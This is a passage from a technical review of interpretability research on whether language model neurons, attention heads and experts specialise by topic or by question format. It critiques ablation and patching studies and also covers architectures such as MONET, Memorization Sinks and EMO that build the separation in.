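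To test whether the common part carries the judgement, the researchers copied its activations from a prompt that led to a rating of 5 into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally get a negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reversed the answer in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed at most 25% of answers on any task, and in Gemma-3-27B the rate ranged from 0% on grammaticality to 97% on similarity. The researchers attribute the failures to the parts that turn a judgement into a particular kind of answer, but acknowledge that the common part may itself work differently in the two formats. The evidence for a judging mechanism independent of format is therefore strong in Qwen2.5-7B and mixed in the other two models.

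### When a topic effect comes from the names

Format can also vary within a set of questions that all use one template. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated a 2024 experiment on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can either recall "Apple" or copy "Google". The original study had identified two heads in GPT-2 small that work against copying. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. (Both studies call this ablation, although it strengthens the heads.)

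The reproduction found a similar overall rise in factual answers, from 5% to 46%. But when Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic, factual answers became the majority in only three categories: vehicles, computers and telecommunications. In all the others, the model still mostly copied the false answer.

Over half the prompts were about vehicles or computers, and nearly all of these asked which company makes a product. The product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Prompts about entertainment tended instead to ask for a celebrity's citizenship or a film's language. The researchers conclude that the important heads depend on the topic, but their explanation suggests only that the intervention works when the model can copy the right answer from the name. They note that they have not separated the effects of topic, wording and leaked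 answers. Comparing "Honda Aviator" with Honda models whose names don't include "Honda" would isolate the effect of leaked answers while keeping the topic the same.

The prompt's format mattered about as much as the heads did. Replacing the second sentence with "What company developed iPhone?" raised the share of factual answers to 50% with no intervention, though on a somewhat different selection of facts. With the heads strengthened as well, the model gave the factual answer on 64% of all 4,329 prompts, or 94% if the roughly 1,400 prompts on which it gave neither answer are excluded. In Llama 3.1 8B, the equivalent intervention on prompts in the original format raised the share only from 15% to 22%.

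### What a question set needs

A set of questions can separate topic from format only if every topic appears in every format, so that geography isn't all open questions and law all multiple choice. Ideally, each fact also appears in every format. The model should produce the answer in at least one format and choose it from a list in at least one other. Within each format, questions on different topics should have similar lengths, relations and types of answer, and the name of the subject should not contain the answer.

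Within every topic, each letter should be the right answer equally often. Suppose the right answer is "C" for 40% of the biology questions but 25% of the law questions, and a neuron's activation is 1 when the model is about to answer "C" and 0.1 otherwise. If the model gets everything right, the neuron's average activation is 0.46 on biology and about 0.33 on law, so it would look weakly specialised for biology. Showing each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, removes this difference. Scoring the text of the answer as well as the letter shows whether the model lacks the fact or only fails to match it to a letter.

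Balance is not enough, because components for a format can still score highly in every topic. The decisive step is to select components in one format and test them in another. Suppose a researcher uses open questions about geography to select neurons, then ablates them. These invented figures show the net damage, in points, expected on new questions under three explanations.

| Test questions | Neurons for geography | Neurons for open questions | Neurons for geography in open questions only |
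|---|---|---|---|
| Geography, open | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Geography, multiple choice | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Biology, open | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Biology, multiple choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experiment that uses only open questions fills in just the first and third rows, so it can't distinguish neurons for geography from neurons for geography in open questions. Testing only geography fills in just the first two rows, which leaves neurons for open questions indistinguishable from neurons for geography in open questions. To fill in all four rows fairly, the researcher should keep only facts that the model recalls correctly in both formats before the ablation, and draw the random control sets from the same layers as the selected neurons.

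## When does specialisation arise in training, and can it be built in?

Most of the experiments so far examined fully trained models. The few that followed a model through training suggest that it first answers questions mainly with general-purpose components, and that specialised components become more common later. It remains unclear whether specialisation makes a model more accurate. Researchers can separate topics much more cleanly by changing a model's design or training, with only a small loss of general ability.

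### How attention heads change roles

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks. They compared 40 snapshots from the first 200,000 training steps with the finished model, trained for about 650,000 steps. They tested each one on 160 facts covering ten relations, with one wording per relation, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa".

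For each token in a sentence, the researchers traced the model's prediction back through the network and kept only the components that contributed more than a set amount. A head's score for a group of tokens is the share of those tokens whose trace includes the head. A head has a role if its score for that role's group of tokens exceeds 0.1. If a head qualifies for several roles, it gets the one listed highest in this table.

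| Role | Tokens that count | Heads in first snapshot | Heads in finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | All tokens in all sentences | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | Subjects and answers in all sentences | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | Answers to the facts of one relation | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | The answer to one fact | 11 | 99 |
| Inactive | (no score above 0.1) | 911 | 601 |

Relation-answer and fact-answer heads together made up 17% of the active heads at the start and 42% at the end. At least 310 heads must have gone from inactive to active. The total number of role changes was higher because many heads moved back and forth, especially between inactive and fact-answer. Heads in the middle layers changed least.

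Some of this movement is probably noise. Most answers have only a few tokens, and a head counts as a fact-answer head if it appears in the trace of just one. The fact-answer heads in the last snapshot had an overlap of only 0.2 with those in the finished model, which means they had about a third of their heads in common if the two sets were equally large. But the model had seen less than a third of its training text by the last snapshot, so the heads still had plenty of time to change.

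The role names also imply more specialisation than the rules establish, because no rule compares one relation with another. Suppose a head appears in the traces of 15% of the answers for every relation and never for a subject. If subjects and answers have equally many tokens, its entity score is only 7.5%, so it counts as a relation-answer head although it appears equally often for all ten relations. Hakimi and colleagues did not ablate the heads to see which facts depended on them.

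The MLP blocks changed much less. Most were general throughout, although many switched to the relation-answer role after 35,000 to 40,000 steps, when accuracy passed 80%. The researchers used a threshold of 0.9 for these blocks instead of 0.1. They point out that a block contains many neurons, so it is likely to look general even if its neurons are specialised.

OLMo-7B learned facts about places sooner than facts about people. Accuracy reached 80% after 25,000 steps for a group of seven relations that mostly concern places, and after 70,000 steps for authors, film directors and chief executives. The model learned official languages first and answered every question about them correctly by 20,000 steps. The researchers suggest that people are harder because the training text mentions many more prominent people than prominent places. A simpler explanation is frequency, since the entities in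 the first group appeared about 92,000 times each on average in a large text corpus, compared with 2,000 for those in the second. The researchers chose only facts that the finished model knows well, so the results show the order in which it learned these facts, not which kinds of fact it learns best.

### Do better models have more specialised neurons?

Hong and colleagues argue that language model components do specialise. They tested 20 models with up to 14 billion parameters on SpecWiki, their set of multiple-choice questions about 525 Wikipedia topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* and the singer Maluma.

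For each topic, they compared every neuron's average activation on the topic's ten questions with its average on 50 questions about five unrelated topics. They ranked the neurons by the size of the difference and set the top 10% in each layer to zero, leaving the first five layers intact. They then repeated this with 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The specialisation score is the average over these five levels of

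$$\frac{|A_{\text{other}} - A_{\text{topic}}|}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A_{\text{topic}}$ and $A_{\text{other}}$ are the accuracies on the topic and on the unrelated questions after the ablation, and $A_{\text{before}}$ is the accuracy on the unrelated questions before it. If accuracy was 80% at first and falls to 35% on the topic and 60% on the other questions, the score is $0.25/0.80$, or about 0.31.

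Across the 20 models, the score had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on SpecWiki. Newer models tended to have higher scores, and so did larger ones. In the Qwen1.5 family, the score rose from 0.019 with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.184 with 14 billion. (Han and colleagues saw no such trend with size, but their smallest main model had 24 billion parameters.)

Part of the correlation may follow from how the score is defined. With four options, guessing gets 25% right, so a weak model has little accuracy to lose. Suppose an ablation removes a share $a$ of the accuracy above guessing on the topic and a share $b$ on the other questions. If the model was equally accurate on both to begin with, the score is

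$$(a - b)\left(1 - \frac{0.25}{A_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

With $a - b = 0.3$, a model with 30% accuracy scores 0.05 and one with 80% accuracy scores 0.21, although their neurons are equally selective.

This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy in the Qwen1.5 family ranged only from 61% to 82%. That difference would raise the score by less than a fifth, but the score rose almost tenfold. Hong and colleagues report a similar trend when the models wrote their answers freely, where guessing rarely works.

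The size of the ablations is a more serious problem. Most of the studies discussed earlier removed at most 2% of the neurons. If losing any 30% of its neurons breaks a small model, its accuracy falls to the same level on all questions and its score is zero. A larger model might survive the loss and score higher without having more specialised neurons. The score does not correct for this, because it does not subtract the damage caused by a random ablation.

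The researchers also selected the neurons with the same questions they used to measure the damage. This probably inflates all the scores, but there is no obvious reason it would inflate them more for better models, so it doesn't explain the correlation by itself.

Hong and colleagues also compared topics within a single model. In both Llama 2 7B and Qwen2-7B, accuracy and the specialisation score were lower for less popular topics. Differences in fragility between models can't explain the lower specialisation scores, but the lower accuracy can explain at least some of the drop.

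Specialisation appears to arise late in ten snapshots of OLMo-2-7B, but this may reflect the model learning the answer format as much as how it stores facts. Accuracy and the specialisation score were both close to zero up to step 210,000. Accuracy then began to rise, while the score stayed below 0.1 until after step 510,000. An accuracy near zero is worse than guessing, which suggests the model was not yet giving usable answers to multiple-choice questions. The earlier OLMo-7B could complete sentences about official languages by step 20,000.

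### Training only the most active neurons

To test whether specialisation improves accuracy, Hong and colleagues continued training Llama 2 7B and Qwen2-7B on web pages about ten popular topics. They changed only the neurons' value vectors, and compared four choices of which to change: all of them, those of the neurons most active on the topics, all except those, or an equal number chosen at random.

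| Value vectors trained | Llama 2 accuracy (%) | Llama 2 score | Qwen2 accuracy (%) | Qwen2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60 | 0.67 | 72 | 0.124 |
| All | 63 | 0.65 | 73 | 0.110 |
| Most active | 67 | 0.72 | 77 | 0.133 |
| All except the most active | 62 | 0.63 | 73 | 0.114 |
| Random | 58 | 0.65 | 71 | 0.122 |

Training the most active neurons gave the highest accuracy and specialisation score in both models. It also worked best when the models wrote their answers freely. The researchers conclude that specialisation helps a model use what it knows.

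The differences are small for an experiment with ten topics. If each topic has ten questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of at least 5 points. The reported spreads around the accuracies, 10 to 30 points, are larger than nearly all the gains. The Llama 2 scores are also suspiciously high, at about five times those of Qwen2, a newer and more accurate model. This is the reverse of the study's main finding, and a misplaced decimal point would explain it.

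Even if the gains are real, specialisation may not have caused them. In the notation of the first section, the gradient for a value vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = m_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

where $L$ is now the training loss and $y$ is the output of the MLP block. A neuron that is barely active on the new text has an $m_j$ close to zero, so its value vector receives hardly any signal. We should therefore expect random neurons to learn less than the most active ones, whether or not any of them is specialised. This doesn't explain why training the most active neurons beat training all of them, but changing fewer weights may simply have disturbed less of what the model already knew. A more direct test would train two models to the same accuracy on the new topics, one with a penalty for sharing neurons between topics, and compare how well they use the facts in new questions.

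### A quarter of a million experts per layer

Some researchers try to make the parts of a model specialise from the start. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, gave each layer 262,144 small experts, so that each could be narrow enough to have a single meaning. Storing that many separate experts would take far too much memory, so Monet builds them from halves. In one version, a layer has 512 input halves and 512 output halves, and expert $(i, j)$ is

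$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\, f(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

where $U_i$ and $b_i$ belong to the input half, $V_j$ and $c_j$ to the output half, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. There are $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$ combinations, but only 1,024 halves to store. The router scores the two sets of halves separately and multiplies the scores. During training, one extra penalty encourages the model to use all the halves about equally, and another encourages the router to choose confidently for each token.

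Many of the experts look narrow. One responds to chemical formulas and another to US states. "Bay" activates one expert when it appears in "Bay Area" and a different one when it appears in "Bayesian".

To test whether experts specialise by subject, Park and colleagues sorted the 57 MMLU subjects into 14 domains. They assigned an expert to a domain if the router gave it at least twice as much weight there as in any other. They then removed the experts for one domain at a time, an average of 2.2% of all experts, and measured accuracy on all 14 domains. Removing the biology experts lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in biology, 1.9 in health and at most 0.8 in every other domain.

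They ran similar tests on three other models. Averaging their results over all the domains gives these losses, in percentage points:

| Model | Parts removed | Loss in the matching domain | Average loss in the other 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | Experts | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| OLMoE | Experts | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Llama-style model | MLP neurons | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 | Sparse autoencoder latents | 4.2 | 4.0 |

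Monet is clearly the most selective of the four, but the comparison is uneven. In Gemma 2, most of the damage probably comes from the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activations, since accuracy fell by similar amounts whichever domain the researchers suppressed. In the Llama-style model, they removed an average of 6% of the neurons per domain, almost three times the share of experts they removed from Monet. No expert in OLMoE, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, met the twofold rule for any domain, so the researchers instead removed the experts that were most often the most active.

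Monet's losses were also small in absolute terms. The version with 1.4 billion parameters scored about 35% on MMLU, 10 points above guessing, so with an average loss of 2.7 points it kept most of its ability in the matching domain. Chemistry lost 5.5 points but law only 0.8. History had the most experts, about 118,000 across the model's six groups of layers, and lost 2.1 points. Much of what the model uses to answer these questions must therefore be in experts that the rule doesn't assign to the domain.

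Programming languages separated far more clearly, as they do in ordinary models. The researchers measured the share of problems that a version of Monet trained on code solved at least once in 100 attempts. Removing the Python experts lowered this share by 30.6 percentage points for Python and by an average of 1.1 points for five other languages. Without them, the model continued one Python function with shell commands and another with C-style code.

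Each expert connects an input half to an output half, and hundreds of other experts share each half. Removing an expert therefore removes the connection but deletes no stored weights. The results show that removing experts can selectively suppress a domain, but not that the model stores that domain in a separate place.

Monet's design slightly reduces general ability. Across eight benchmarks, the better of its two versions scored 0.6 to 1.0 points below Llama-style models of similar size trained on the same text, and 0.7 to 1.7 points below them when the prompts included five examples. All these models were trained on only 100 billion tokens, so it is unclear whether the gap would stay this small with more training. *Research log MONET PEER sparse experts* also reports that Monet and a related design handle attention sinks poorly. These are tokens, such as the first one in a text, that attract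 a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Adding a small ordinary MLP block helped but made the model somewhat less interpretable.

### Neurons reserved for memorised text

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, set out to isolate passages that a model has learned word for word. They first checked whether ordinary training does this by itself. They trained a small model on 20,000 short stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. For a second model, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories.

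After training, the researchers looked for the neurons responsible for the repeated text and removed them. Selecting neurons with integrated gradients was highly effective for the random strings and did little other harm, but it worked much less well for the ordinary stories. Another selection method damaged the model's general language ability more when the memorised text was ordinary. A model may need dedicated neurons to reproduce a random string, but it can reproduce a story largely with the neurons it uses for language in general. The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions, training a simplified two-layer network does not lead to a solution that separates memorisation from general language ability.

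One remedy Ghosal and colleagues tried was to let the repeated text change only a reserved set of neurons and all other text change only the rest. The model became worse at predicting new text. Removing the reserved neurons made it worse still, because the other neurons had learned while the reserved ones were active and had come to depend on them.

Their own method shares 70% of the neurons in each MLP block across all texts and treats the remaining 30% as a pool. Each text has an identifying number that switches on the same 30% of the pool every time the text appears, so each text uses about 9% of the block's neurons in addition to the shared ones. Anything useful for many texts builds up in the shared neurons. Later texts tend to overwrite information specific to one text there, but it survives in the pool, where other texts interfere less often. After training, the researchers delete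 the pool.

They tested the method on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on web text and repeated stories. With ordinary training, the models' loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. The method closed at least half of this gap. Models trained with the method predicted new text about as well as ordinarily trained ones, so they kept the benefit of seeing the stories several times.

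The separation is therefore partial, and it depends on knowing which texts are copies of each other. The method still worked when 10% of the identifying numbers were wrong, but much less well when half were. It reduced general ability more in smaller models.

A fact such as the capital of France poses a different problem, because it appears in thousands of texts with different identifying numbers. The fact is useful for many texts, so the method would leave it in the shared neurons. The researchers suggest labelling texts by topic or source instead, but haven't tested this.

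### One pool of experts per document

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min) provides the closest comparison with ordinary training. It trains two mixture-of-experts models with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. Both have 128 experts per layer, of which 8 run for each token. In the ordinary model, the router can pick any experts for each token. In the EMO model, it first picks a pool of experts for the whole document, and every token in that document has to use experts from the pool. The pool size varies randomly between documents. The EMO model is trained without labels for what each document is about.

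The usual load-balancing penalty would work against this arrangement if it applied to only a few documents at a time, so the researchers applied it across a much larger set.

They then kept only the experts that the router used most for one MMLU domain and removed the rest. These are the average accuracies over 16 domains, in per cent:

| Experts kept per layer | Ordinary model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
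| 128 (all) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| 64 | 39.4 | 42.5 |
| 32 | 30.8 | 41.4 |
| 16 | 24.6 | 39.9 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 36.1 |

When each model kept only a quarter of its experts, EMO lost 1.4 points and the ordinary model lost 11.6. With all their experts, EMO scored slightly higher than the ordinary model on MMLU and up to 1.9 points lower on the other four sets of benchmarks.

Results on a miscellaneous category, which the averages leave out, are some evidence that the 32 experts kept for biology would not also do well on law. In a version of EMO trained on less text, keeping only 32 experts lowered scores by 12 points on the miscellaneous questions and by 1 point on the specific domains. If any 32 frequently used experts were enough for most questions, scores on the miscellaneous ones should have fallen no more than scores on the others.

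Wang, Bhagia and Min also grouped tokens by the experts the router chose for them. In the ordinary model, the groups were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions or forms of "to be". In EMO, they were topics such as health, US politics and film reviews. The tokens of one document end up together partly by design, but the training did not require different documents about health to use the same experts.

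These designs show that a model can keep topics apart without losing much ability, but not that ordinary models do so. EMO's twin is good evidence that ordinary training on the same text leaves the experts for a domain much less self-contained. Separation at a finer level may still arise without such designs. Herbst and colleagues found that one neuron in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model could often detect a concept about as well as a larger set of neurons.

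An ordinary model can also acquire some of this separation late in training. After a final stretch of training with document pools, the ordinary model scored 42.3% with all its experts and 38.8% with the best 32 for each domain, a loss of 3.5 points instead of 11.6.
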